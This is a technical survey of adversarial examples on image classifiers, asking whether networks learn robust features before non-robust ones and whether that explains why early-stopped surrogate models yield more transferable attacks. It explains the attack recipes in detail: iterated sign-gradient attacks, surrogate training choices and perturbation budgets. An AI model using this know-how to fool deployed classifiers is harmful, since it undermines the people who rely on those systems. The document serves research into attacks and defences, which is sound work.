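# Does the order in which neural networks learn robust and non-robust features predict adversarial transfer?

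## Adversarial examples, transfer and the two kinds of feature

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. If the input is a picture, the changed version usually looks the same to a person as the original. A picture altered to fool one neural network often also fools a network with a different design, sometimes even one trained on different images. This is called adversarial transfer, and it lets an attacker prepare examples on their own network and then use them on a system whose workings they cannot see. One influential explanation of transfer divides the patterns that networks learn into robust features, which survive small changes to the input, and non-robust features, which do not.

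Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered a set of photographs until AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every one an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

### How an attack finds one

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that an attack may make to an input, under a chosen measure of size. Most work on transfer limits the change to each colour value separately (the ℓ∞ norm). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that digital images often store only 256 levels per value, so they discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. Papers therefore usually give budgets as multiples of 1/255, such as 4/255 or 16/255. Other experiments limit the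 straight-line distance between the two images (the ℓ2 norm), and the two kinds of budget are easy to confuse. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over them allows a change of about 2.3/255 to each.

Training a network means computing its loss, a number that is high when the network is wrong, and moving the network's weights in the direction that lowers it. An attack holds the weights still and moves the input in the direction that raises the loss. The standard version, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual yardstick, repeats a single step:

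$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value increases the loss. It moves every value by $\alpha$ in that direction, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then pulls back any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses ten steps in its benchmark, with ε = 16/255 and α = 1.6/255, so a value whose gradient never changes sign ends exactly ε from where it started. A targeted attack runs the same loop but lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class.

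The rest of the argument uses this procedure to measure vulnerability. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable at that budget, but failure is much weaker evidence of robustness, since a better search might have succeeded. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This makes the procedure a fairly trustworthy measure for the network under attack, though a less neutral one when the examples are tested on a different network.

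### Surrogates, targets and training runs

The attacker uses the gradients of one network, the surrogate model, to create adversarial examples, then tries them on a different network, the target model. The success rate is the share of these examples that the target misclassifies.

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Examples made against one small network caused a 20.3% error rate on a somewhat smaller one. Random noise caused no errors on the smaller network, even though it distorted the images more than the adversarial changes did (0.1 against 0.065 on their measure). This suggests that the transferred errors depend on the direction of the adversarial changes, not just their size.

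In recent tests, transfer still varied widely with the target model and the attack. Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with the ten-step procedure on 1,000 ImageNet-type images. The examples fooled the ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different architecture, only 7.5% of the time. A single full-size step fooled the surrogate much less often (49.2%) but transferred better, fooling VGG-16 54.6% of the time and ViT 11.9%. Ten steps with momentum, a running average of past gradients, raised those rates to 57.9% and 14.5%. Comparing two surrogates is therefore meaningful only when the attack, budget and targets are the same.

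The surrogate is trained in epochs, each of which is one pass through the training images. A checkpoint is the set of weights saved at one moment of training. The learning rate sets the size of the training steps, and learning-rate decay is a planned cut in that rate. One CIFAR-10 schedule in *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) runs for 150 epochs and divides the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100, so the last third of training uses a hundredth of the original rate.

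Early stopping means using a checkpoint from before the end of the planned training run. It is usually used to prevent overfitting. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues describe a digit classifier whose training ended once the error on held-out images had not fallen for 100 epochs. Attackers also use early stopping because adversarial examples made with a partly trained surrogate often transfer better.

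Adversarial training changes what the network learns from. At each step an attack perturbs the training images, and the network then learns to classify the perturbed versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches all changes δ within the budget for the one that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered inputs. Their 2017 CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still lists adversarial training among the three classes of defence that have proved resilient, though it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

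### Useful features and robust features

The transfer literature takes the terms "robust feature" and "non-robust feature" from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019). The paper uses the simplest case, in which the label $y$ is either +1 or −1. It defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature might measure how furry an image is, or something no person would notice.

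A feature is useful (ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero) if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

It is robustly useful if that agreement survives the worst change within the budget, for some γ above zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful feature is non-robust if it fails this test for every γ ≥ 0. Both conditions concern averages, so a robust feature may still flip on some images.

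Two made-up measurements show the difference. Suppose the first always equals $0.5y$, the second always equals $0.05y$, and the budget allows a change of up to 0.1 to each. When $y = 1$, the worst change lowers the first from 0.5 to 0.4, which keeps its sign, and the second from 0.05 to −0.05, which flips it. After scaling to variance one (multiplying by 2 and by 20), both have an average agreement with $y$ of exactly 1 on clean data. Under attack, the agreement falls to 0.8 for the first and −1 for the second.

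Suppose a classifier adds the two scaled features and predicts from the sign of the sum. On clean inputs, the sum is 2 in the correct direction. Under attack, it is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the classifier is wrong even though one of the two features still has the correct sign. A classifier that used only the large measurement would have been correct. Standard training doesn't favor that classifier, because any useful feature lowers the loss, but adversarial training does, because it computes the loss on the attacked values.

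The example also shows that robustness depends on the budget. The small measurement keeps its sign with a budget of 0.04, so it counts as robust, but even the large one flips with a budget of 0.6. An attack can therefore exploit a "robust" feature if it has a larger budget or uses a different measure of size.

In real images, non-robust features rarely correspond to anything a person could name. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), which extends the idea to medical scans, describes isolated non-robust features as noise-like patterns.

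### Four altered versions of CIFAR-10

Because nobody can list the features of a deep network and delete the non-robust ones, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images so that, as far as possible, only one kind of feature would predict the label. They built four of these separated-feature datasets and trained new networks on them with standard training.

The robust set starts from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The network's representation of an image is the list of activations in its second-to-last layer, which are the features that the final layer combines into a decision. To replace a picture of a frog, the procedure picks another training image at random, perhaps a truck, and adjusts its pixels over 1,000 steps until the network's representation of it matches that of the frog. The result goes into the new dataset with the label "frog". Because the starting image is random,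 whatever is left of the truck has no connection with the label, so features that the adversarially trained network ignores should become useless for predicting the label. This assumes that the adjustment leaves those features alone.

The non-robust set comes from the same procedure, but with a standard network instead of the adversarially trained one. Its images mostly still look like their random starting points, so the labels seem wrong to a person. The name "non-robust" is slightly imprecise, because the procedure preserves whatever features a standard network relies on, which may include some robust ones.

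Two relabelled sets isolate the non-robust signal more strictly. A targeted attack on a standard network, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, perturbs each training image towards another class, which becomes the image's label, so only the small perturbation supports the new label. The new class is random in the random-label set. In the shifted-label set, it is always the next class in the list, so a dog imperceptibly perturbed towards "frog" is labelled "frog".

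Ilyas and colleagues tested all the resulting networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would score 10%.

| Training data | Unaltered test images | Attacked, ε = 0.25 (ℓ2) | Attacked, ε = 0.5 (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
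| Random-label set | 63.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Shifted-label set | 43.7% | not reported | not reported |

Ordinary training on the robust set produced a network with real resistance to attack, so vulnerability depends partly on the data, not just on the training method. The network was still much less resistant than adversarially trained ones. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the gap partly to overfitting and partly to the difference between altered and ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to non-robust features that remain in the robust set.

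The shifted-label result is the most informative of the six. A network that learned from the visible content of that set would classify every dog as a frog and score close to zero on the real test set. The trained network scored 43.7%, and it matched the shifted labels on only 16.2% of test images. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the set with perturbations from an adversarially trained network. These perturbations should contain little non-robust signal. The pattern reversed, with 5.8% accuracy on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

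The random-label set is weaker evidence despite its higher score, because a targeted attack can add a faint trace of a robust feature, which random labels don't cancel. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) used robust features alone and got 23.5% test accuracy from the random-label set, compared with 6.81% from the shifted-label set.

How strongly networks prefer the non-robust signal seems to depend on the set-up. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) repeated the shifted-label experiment with a smaller network and a per-pixel budget of 8/255. The new network scored 23.7% on the true labels, far higher than if it had learned only visible content. But it scored 40.4% on the shifted labels, which are the ones a network relying on visible content would predict.

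Nakkiran also objected to the definition as vacuous, because for any robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. If the earlier example also had a third measurement that is always zero in real images, the large measurement plus a big multiple of this blank one would be a useful feature that an attack can flip, but all of its usefulness would come from the robust part. The objection seems right about the formula. It is a weaker objection to the experiments, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued in *Discussion and Author Responses* when replying to a similar construction. If attacks changed only such useless components, a network trained on the shifted-label set would learn nothing that helps on real test images, but it does learn something that helps. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test of usefulness, which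 is whether features taken from supervised classifiers also serve other kinds of learning.

### Transfer through shared features

If non-robust features belong to the data, two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same ones, which is how Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer. In the two-measurement example, an attack that shifts the small measurement by 0.1 will fool any classifier that relies heavily on that measurement, but not one that ignores it. This holds whichever classifier the attacker used to design the attack.

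In a similar account from 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave almost linearly and that different networks end up with similar weights, so changing an input in one direction causes errors in all of them. The newer account adds that these shared directions are patterns that help to classify unaltered images. If that is right, an architecture that learns a lot from another network's adversarial perturbations should also be easy to fool with them, which can be tested.

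Ilyas and colleagues checked this with five architectures. They trained each on the shifted-label set made from a ResNet-50 and recorded its accuracy on the real test set. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. Architectures that learned more from the shifted-label set were also fooled more often. Five architectures is a small sample, and some other property of an architecture could affect both measurements.

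Stronger support came from Nakkiran, although he set out to show that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with features. His attack pushes an image towards a wrong class for one network while keeping ten other networks' predictions correct. With a budget of 8/255, a standard attack succeeded on its own network 99.6% of the time and transferred to a newly trained one 52.1% of the time. His attack succeeded 98.6% of the time but transferred only 0.8% of the time. When he built a shifted-label set from these non-transferring examples, a network trained on it scored 2.5% on the true labels, against 23.7% with the standard attack. The examples that did not transfer therefore contained almost nothing a new network could learn from. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such network-specific examples exist and noted that the new result fell on the trend line of their five architectures.

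Crawford and colleagues have since estimated how common the two sorts are. They count an adversarial example as feature-based if it also changes the output of four copies of the network trained from different random starts. On CIFAR-10, small perturbation budgets produced many examples specific to one network, and beyond a certain budget most examples were feature-based. Since this test already measures transfer, it cannot prove on its own that transfer comes from features, but a separate check adds evidence. Under random flips, crops and similar distortions, examples from a standard attack kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, as a real pattern in the image should, while examples designed not to transfer kept it about 4% of the time.

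Standard networks may overlap less than the 2019 account suggests. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the input regions to which various classifiers are sensitive and found almost no similarity between pairs of standard networks, but consistent similarity among adversarially trained ones. A plain iterated attack also transferred weakly between standard networks and better between adversarially trained ones. Shared features can still explain these results, but the features two networks share need not be the ones that are brittle at small perturbation budgets, and how much a surrogate has in common with its targets may depend heavily on how it was trained.

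## The robust-first hypothesis and what it predicts

The easiest change an attacker can make to a surrogate's training is to stop it early, and the robust-first hypothesis is an explanation of why that helps. According to the hypothesis, a network in standard training learns mainly robust features at first and non-robust features later. A checkpoint from partway through training would therefore have a higher proportion of robust features, and adversarial examples that exploit those features transfer better. Benz, Zhang and Kweon made this whole argument in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2021).

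### Where the hypothesis came from

An older idea is that networks learn simple patterns before complicated ones. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) illustrates this with points in a disc, labelled by a wavy curve, with 10% of the labels wrong. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the usual training method.) The network first learns an almost straight boundary, then a more complex one, and finally fits the wrong labels too. But a simple pattern is not necessarily robust. The two measurements in the earlier example are equally simple, yet only the large one survives the attack.

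In *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (April 2020), Wang and Horne asked whether networks use mainly robust features early in training and come to depend on non-robust ones later. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and attacked it every four epochs, more often at the start. They counted only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so that a barely trained network's ordinary mistakes would not count as successful attacks. The success rate of per-pixel attacks rose slightly as accuracy climbed from 60% to 80%, then levelled off. Wang and Horne concluded that networks use both kinds of feature from the start, and that their use of non-robust features grows somewhat early in training.

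Six months later, Benz and colleagues gave a more definite answer while studying batch normalization, a common network component that rescales internal activations using the average and spread of the current batch of images. The first version of their paper, *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2020), reported that adding it to a ResNet-50 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 95.6%, but cut accuracy under a small ℓ2 attack from 29.2% to 9.2%. They suspected that batch normalization pushes networks towards non-robust features. To check this, they followed networks through training and found that the networks learned robust features first. They connected this order to earlier evidence that networks learn coarse, low-frequency patterns before fine, high-frequency ones, since researchers widely regard non-robust features as high-frequency.

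Researchers linked the hypothesis to early stopping in 2021. In March, Vikram Nitin stated the order of learning in the title of a paper, *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Robust Features before Non-Robust*. Zhang, Cho and colleagues recommended early stopping in *Early Stop and Adversarial Training Yield Better Surrogate Model*. The final version of Benz and colleagues' paper, published in October, added two ways to improve surrogates, leaving out batch normalization and stopping training early. With a plain iterated attack on ImageNet, leaving batch normalization out of a ResNet-50 surrogate raised the success rate against VGG-19 from 71.6% to 87.0%. Zhang, Benz and Kweon worked on both of the last two papers, so the hypothesis has fewer independent sources than it seems to.

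In 2023, Gubri and colleagues described the robust-first hypothesis as the commonly accepted explanation of why early stopping helps, but argued that it is wrong. They called it the "RFs/NRFs evolution hypothesis" (RFs are robust features and NRFs are non-robust features).

### Three links in the argument

The hypothesis combines three claims:

1. Order: training learns robust features before non-robust ones.
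2. Reliance: an early checkpoint therefore relies relatively more on robust features than the final network does.
3. Transfer: perturbations of robust features fool other networks more often than perturbations of non-robust features.

Early stopping can improve transfer for the reason the hypothesis gives only if all three are true. It could still improve transfer if they were all false, because it also changes other properties of the network, such as its sharpness (how fast the training loss rises when the weights move slightly).

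Since standard training rewards any useful feature, robust or not, the definitions give no reason to expect a particular order. Any order must come from which features gradient descent finds fastest. Benz and colleagues say that networks need robust features to get started, based partly on the finding that their networks learned slowly from non-robust features alone. This is a reason to expect some order, but it doesn't explain how that order arises.

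Even if the order claim is true, the reliance claim may fail because of timing. On CIFAR-10, Gubri and colleagues found that the checkpoints just after epoch 50 of 150 transferred best. Suppose the network learns non-robust features during the first ten epochs, and its mixture of robust and non-robust features then stays constant. Robust features would still have come first, but the checkpoint from epoch 54 would have the same mixture as the final network, so the order could not explain why it transfers better.

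The features a network relies on can also differ from the features an attack exploits. The classifier in the two-measurement example adds 2 times the large measurement to 20 times the small one, so that both count equally on clean inputs. An attack with a limit on straight-line distance follows the gradient, which is (2, 20). With a budget of 0.1, it lowers the small, non-robust measurement by almost 0.1 and the large, robust one by only about 0.01. For the attack to change both equally, the robust feature would have to count ten times as much as the non-robust one on clean inputs. Real networks are far more complicated, but a modest rise in the share of robust features may hardly change the adversarial examples.

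Adversarially trained networks are better starting points for learning new tasks, which is also called transfer, so Benz and colleagues guessed that such networks would also be better surrogates for transfer attacks. A preliminary test supported this guess. The analogy between the two kinds of transfer is loose, since learning a new task means reusing a network's features, whereas adversarial transfer requires a different network to have the same weakness.

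The transfer claim also requires a perturbation budget large enough to flip features that count as robust under a smaller budget. Gubri and colleagues' default budget on CIFAR-10 is 4/255 per colour value, which allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.87, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tested robustness only up to 0.5.

### What "robust first" can mean

"Robust first" could describe three different histories. The amounts in this table are invented.

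| What happens | Early checkpoint (robust / non-robust) | End of training (robust / non-robust) | Robust share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict succession | 6 / 0 | 6 / 6 | 100% → 50% |
| Falling share | 4 / 1 | 6 / 6 | 80% → 50% |
| Forgetting | 6 / 1 | 3 / 6 | 86% → 33% |

Under strict succession, the network starts learning non-robust features only after it has finished learning the robust ones. If the transfer claim is right, transfer should rise until that point and then fall. The network should also be hard to attack until then. Wang and Horne's results are evidence against this version, and Benz and colleagues claim only that networks learn "mainly" robust features first.

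In the falling-share version, both kinds of feature keep growing, but the non-robust kind grows faster. Benz and colleagues' framework fits this version best because it treats the robustness of a network's features as the ratio of robust to non-robust ones. The final network has more robust features than the early one, so early stopping can improve transfer only if transfer depends on the share of robust features rather than their amount. That is plausible because an attack has a fixed budget to divide among features. This version also suggests that, instead of stopping early, one could attack the final network in a way that concentrates on its robust features.

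Forgetting means the network loses robust features it once had. Benz and colleagues saw partial forgetting in an experiment where the two kinds of feature pointed to different labels. If this also happens in ordinary training, an early checkpoint contains robust features that no attack on the final network can recover. But most targets are fully trained, so they would have forgotten robust features too, and perturbations of those features would affect them less. The falling-share version avoids this problem because the targets keep their robust features.

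Something like forgetting does occur with a different type of robustness, resistance to natural corruptions such as noise and blur. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that the early layers of a ResNet-18 responded most similarly to clean and corrupted images early in training, and that the responses then became less similar. Deeper layers showed no such decline. Freezing the early layers of a ResNet-50 partway through training raised its accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 39.2% to 42.5%. Accuracy reached 43.1% when those layers were returned to an earlier state and then trained only gently.

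This supports the robust-first hypothesis only indirectly, because resistance to corruption does not always accompany resistance to attack. Benz and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that adversarial training makes networks more resistant to noise but less resistant to fog and changes in contrast.

### Four predictions

If the hypothesis is right, transfer should fall as the share of robust features falls, except in the first epochs, when transfer rises steeply because the surrogate is still learning the task. A curve that rises and then falls is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since any theory in which early networks have learned too little and late ones become too specialised predicts the same shape. A proper test would measure the robust share separately and check whether it falls during the same epochs as transfer.

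Gubri and colleagues reasoned that, over the course of training, transfer should fall for a surrogate trained on the robust set and rise for one trained on the non-robust set, so that the two curves form an X. The predicted fall doesn't quite follow from the hypothesis, because a surrogate that sees only robust features has no non-robust features to acquire. Its transfer should fall only if it forgets what it has learned. The hypothesis does predict that early stopping should lose most of its benefit for both surrogates, because neither has a mixture of robust and non-robust features that can change.

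The hypothesis makes a clearer prediction for Gubri and colleagues' reversed test, in which adversarial examples from a surrogate trained on ordinary images are tried on targets trained on the separated robust and non-robust sets. As the surrogate relies proportionally less on robust features, its examples should fool the robust target less often and the non-robust targets more often. Gubri and colleagues did not find this X-shaped pattern, with one success rate falling as the other rises, in either test.

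The hypothesis also predicts that the best time to stop training depends on which features the network has learned, not on the learning-rate schedule. Suppose an attacker trains two surrogates that differ only in whether the learning rate drops at epoch 50 or epoch 100. If non-robust features build up steadily, the best checkpoint should come at about the same epoch in both. Gubri and colleagues report that it instead moves with the drop, so the drop itself must matter.

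Such a result would not quite rule out the hypothesis, because the lower learning rate might allow the network to learn non-robust features. Benz and colleagues found that a high initial learning rate, such as 0.5, led to a higher measure of feature robustness early in training but a lower one at the end. A full test would therefore measure the features before and after the learning rate drops.

Finally, surrogates with more robust features should transfer better, regardless of how they got them. Adversarial training can produce such surrogates without early stopping, so researchers can test the transfer claim separately from the claims about order and reliance. Recent results are mixed. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that examples from adversarially trained surrogates transfer better than examples from standard ones, especially to other adversarially trained networks. *On the Trade-Off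 Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by robustness and tested one from each tenth of the ranking. The correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. Ten networks is a small sample, and all of them already had defences. Both results could be right if some robustness improves a surrogate's transfer but additional robustness doesn't.

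### The conflict with shared non-robust features

The transfer claim seems to contradict Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which adversarial examples transfer because networks share non-robust features. If they are right, we might expect the fully trained network to be the better surrogate, because it has learned more of the features its targets use.

The two-measurement example shows how both accounts could be partly right. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can flip only the small measurement, so the attack transfers only to networks that use it. With a budget of 0.6, the large measurement is the better one to flip if nearly every network uses it and only some use the small one. Which features transfer best therefore depends on the budget and on how widely networks share each feature.

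Zhang, Cho and colleagues proposed a resolution in their subtitle, *Very Non-Robust Features Harm Adversarial Transferability*. Non-robustness has degrees, and on this view only the most brittle features harm transfer. One natural scale is the smallest change that flips a feature, which is just over 0.05 for the small measurement and just over 0.5 for the large one. Moderately brittle features could be shared by many networks and account for the transfer that Ilyas and colleagues describe. The most brittle ones might be particular to a single network, so changing them would use up an attack's budget without helping it transfer. This would fit Crawford and colleagues' finding that small budgets produce many adversarial examples specific to one network.

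The graded version is harder to test. The non-robust set presumably contains features of varying brittleness. If a surrogate trained on it learns the moderately brittle ones first and the most brittle ones last, early stopping would help that surrogate too, and there would be no X. The missing X is therefore evidence against a simple division into two kinds of feature, but not necessarily against the graded version. A direct test would have to separate features by the size of the change needed to flip them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that non-robust features are typically entangled with robust ones, which may make this difficult.

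## Theory: two models of training that predict opposite orders

Theorists can follow gradient descent exactly only in simplified networks, and two of these simplifications predict opposite orders of feature learning. In a very wide network trained in tiny steps, robust features mostly come first. In a small convolutional network trained on artificial images full of weak patterns, the non-robust feature comes first, and the network hardly learns the robust one.

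### Very wide networks

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, made the case for robust first using a known result about width. Suppose a network trains on $n$ images with squared error as its loss. Let $f$ be the list of its current outputs on those images and $y$ the list of correct labels. One small step of gradient descent changes the outputs by about

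$$\Delta f = \eta\,\Theta\,(y - f)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, an $n \times n$ matrix. Its entry for two images measures how much a step that raises the output on one also raises the output on the other. This matrix changes as the weights change in ordinary networks, but it stays constant in the limit of infinite width, with suitable starting weights and very small steps.

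A constant table makes training easy to solve. An eigenvector of $\Theta$ is a pattern of outputs across the $n$ images that $\Theta$ merely rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue, $\lambda$. Gradient descent corrects each of these patterns independently, and the remaining error in each shrinks at a rate proportional to $\lambda$. If the outputs start at zero, then by time $t$ the network has fitted this fraction of the pattern:

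$$1 - e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

Suppose a robust component has $\lambda = 10$, a non-robust component has $\lambda = 0.1$, and both contribute equally to the output once the network has fitted them.

| $\eta t$ | Fitted, λ = 10 | Fitted, λ = 0.1 | Robust share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 3% | 97% |
| 3 | 100% | 26% | 79% |
| 30 | 100% | 95% | 51% |

The same fractions apply to new images. Tsilivis and Kempe define a feature $f^{(i)}(x)$ as the part of the fully trained network's output on image $x$ that comes from eigenvector $i$. At time $t$ the output is

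$$f_t(x) = \sum_i \left(1 - e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\right) f^{(i)}(x)$$

Every bracket rises towards 1 and never falls, so the network never unlearns a feature. If robust features have the large eigenvalues, the model gives the falling-share version of the hypothesis.

Whether robust features have large eigenvalues depends on the data. Tsilivis and Kempe computed kernels for several fully connected and convolutional architectures, using MNIST and the cars and aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. They used each feature alone as a classifier and measured its accuracy on held-out images, before and after a one-step attack on that feature alone. Among the first 100 features, those with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Some were recognisable, such as the fourth, which seemed to represent an image's dominant colour, and the fifth, which seemed to represent its horizontal edges. Many others predicted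 the label well but failed under attack, and these looked random.

Tsilivis and Kempe's test for robustness was lenient. They count a feature as robust if the attack can't push its accuracy close to zero, so a feature that is right 30% of the time under attack would pass, even though random guessing between cars and aeroplanes would be right 50% of the time. A one-step attack can also miss changes that a longer search would find. These problems make the label on any one feature less reliable than the trend along the spectrum.

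### Why large eigenvalues and robustness go together

*Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) proves part of this pattern. Under a smoothness condition, the maximum change an attack can make to a kernel feature is proportional to $1/\lambda$. This maximum differs by a factor of 100 between the two components in the table.

The reason is that the network has to amplify a component with a small eigenvalue to fit the labels, which also amplifies any perturbation to it, as with the small measurement in the two-measurement example. But the proof gives only an upper limit, so it allows features with small eigenvalues to be fragile without showing that they are.

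Singh and colleagues also proved a result that weakens the link between learning order and robustness. They studied a model that learns only a weighted sum of fixed features, as the last layer of a network does. Gradient descent again learns the directions with the largest eigenvalues first, but those directions are robust only if they line up with the true signal. They score a direction's robustness as its eigenvalue times the square of its overlap with the signal. A direction with eigenvalue 10 and overlap 0.1 scores 0.1, while one with eigenvalue 1 and overlap 1 scores 1. The model learns the first direction ten times as fast as the second, although the first is less robust. Large variation that has little to do with the label, such as differences in lighting, could produce a direction like the first.

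Tsilivis and Kempe connect their finding to evidence that networks fit low-frequency functions first. Benz and colleagues made a similar-sounding argument about low-frequency image patterns, but they meant a different kind of frequency. A low-frequency function is one whose output changes slowly as the image changes, which is close to a definition of robustness, while a low-frequency image pattern is a coarse one, like a broad patch of sky. A classifier that adds up the pixels of a fine checkerboard is a very smooth function of a high-frequency pattern, so the kernel result doesn't show that networks learn coarse image patterns before fine ones.

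### What the kernel model implies for early stopping

Even if this model has the order right, it supports early stopping less than it seems to. Tsilivis and Kempe trained two-layer networks with 1,000 and 10,000 units, close to the fixed-kernel regime. Networks with different random initializations had nearly identical loss gradients, close to the kernel's. Adversarial examples computed from the kernel, without training any network, lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as each network's own adversarial examples did, eventually to 0%.

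Two such networks with the same architecture and training data would end up with almost the same weaknesses. The fully trained surrogate should then be nearly ideal for attacking a fully trained target, and better than an early checkpoint. Early stopping could still help against other architectures if they share the fast features but not the slow ones. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the top five features looked much alike across seven kernels, which supports the idea that architectures share the fast features, but it remains an assumption that they don't share the slow ones.

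The model also predicts the wrong timing. It depends on the learning rate and time only through their product $\eta t$, so cutting the learning rate slows every change. Gubri and colleagues train for 150 epochs and divide the rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100. The three stages contribute to $\eta t$ in the proportions 50, 5 and 0.5, so about 90% of the final $\eta t$ accumulates before the first cut. If $\eta t$ reaches 30 at the end, the slow component in the table is already 93% fitted at epoch 50 and only reaches 95% by epoch 150. The mixture of features would hardly change in the last 100 epochs, yet Gubri and colleagues found that the best checkpoint comes just after the cut and shifts when the cut is moved. Something outside the fixed-kernel model must cause the later fall in transfer.

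In practical networks, the kernel changes during training. Tsilivis and Kempe followed a six-layer convolutional network through 200 epochs of standard training on CIFAR-10. Its kernel changed direction substantially at first and then more slowly, and was still growing in size much later. The features with the largest eigenvalues at the start may therefore not be the ones the network finally uses.

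### Many weak patches against one strong one

Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analysed a network whose features do change. They had to invent the data to make this possible. Each artificial image consists of separate patches, and each class $y$ has a robust feature $u_y$ and a non-robust feature $v_y$. A patch contains one of the two, plus noise:

$$x_p = \alpha_p u_y + \xi_p \quad \text{or} \quad x_p = \beta_p v_y + \xi_p$$

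Few patches contain the robust feature, but it is strong, with $\alpha$ much larger than $\beta$. The non-robust feature is weak but dense. Li and Li compare this to a photograph of a cat, in which a few patches show something obvious, such as an ear, and most of the others look like noise to a person. The perturbation budget is large enough to replace the non-robust feature in every patch with another class's, but too small to remove the robust feature.

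The network has two layers. Each filter computes a dot product with every patch, passes each product through an activation function, and sums the outputs. The activation is zero for negative inputs, grows as the $q$-th power of small positive inputs, and is linear for larger ones. Li and Li mainly use $q = 3$.

Suppose a filter has weight $A$ on the robust feature and weight $B$ on the non-robust one. A robust patch gives the filter an input of $\alpha A$, so the slope of the activation is proportional to $(\alpha A)^{q-1}$. The chain rule multiplies this by another $\alpha$. Early in training, and ignoring noise, the weights therefore grow as

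$$A \leftarrow A + c\,A^{q-1}\sum_{\text{robust}} \alpha_p^{\,q}, \qquad B \leftarrow B + c\,B^{q-1}\sum_{\text{non-robust}} \beta_p^{\,q}$$

The factor $c$, which combines the learning rate with the network's current error, is the same in both. If the weights start out equal, the feature with the larger sum grows faster.

Li and Li's simulation uses 16 patches. One contains the robust feature with strength 2, which gives a sum of $2^3 = 8$. The other fifteen contain the non-robust feature with strength 1, which gives $15 \times 1^3 = 15$. The larger sum predicts that the non-robust feature dominates, as it did in the simulation.

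The lead grows quickly, because each weight's growth depends on its own square. Treating the steps as continuous, the two rules give

$$\frac{1}{A_0} - \frac{1}{A} = \frac{8}{15}\left(\frac{1}{B_0} - \frac{1}{B}\right)$$

where $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the starting weights. If both are 0.01, then by the time $B$ has grown a hundredfold to 1, $A$ has only about doubled, to 0.021. The network now classifies its training images well, so its error is small and both weights almost stop growing. The robust feature isn't simply late. It has lost most of the error signal that would have taught it to the network.

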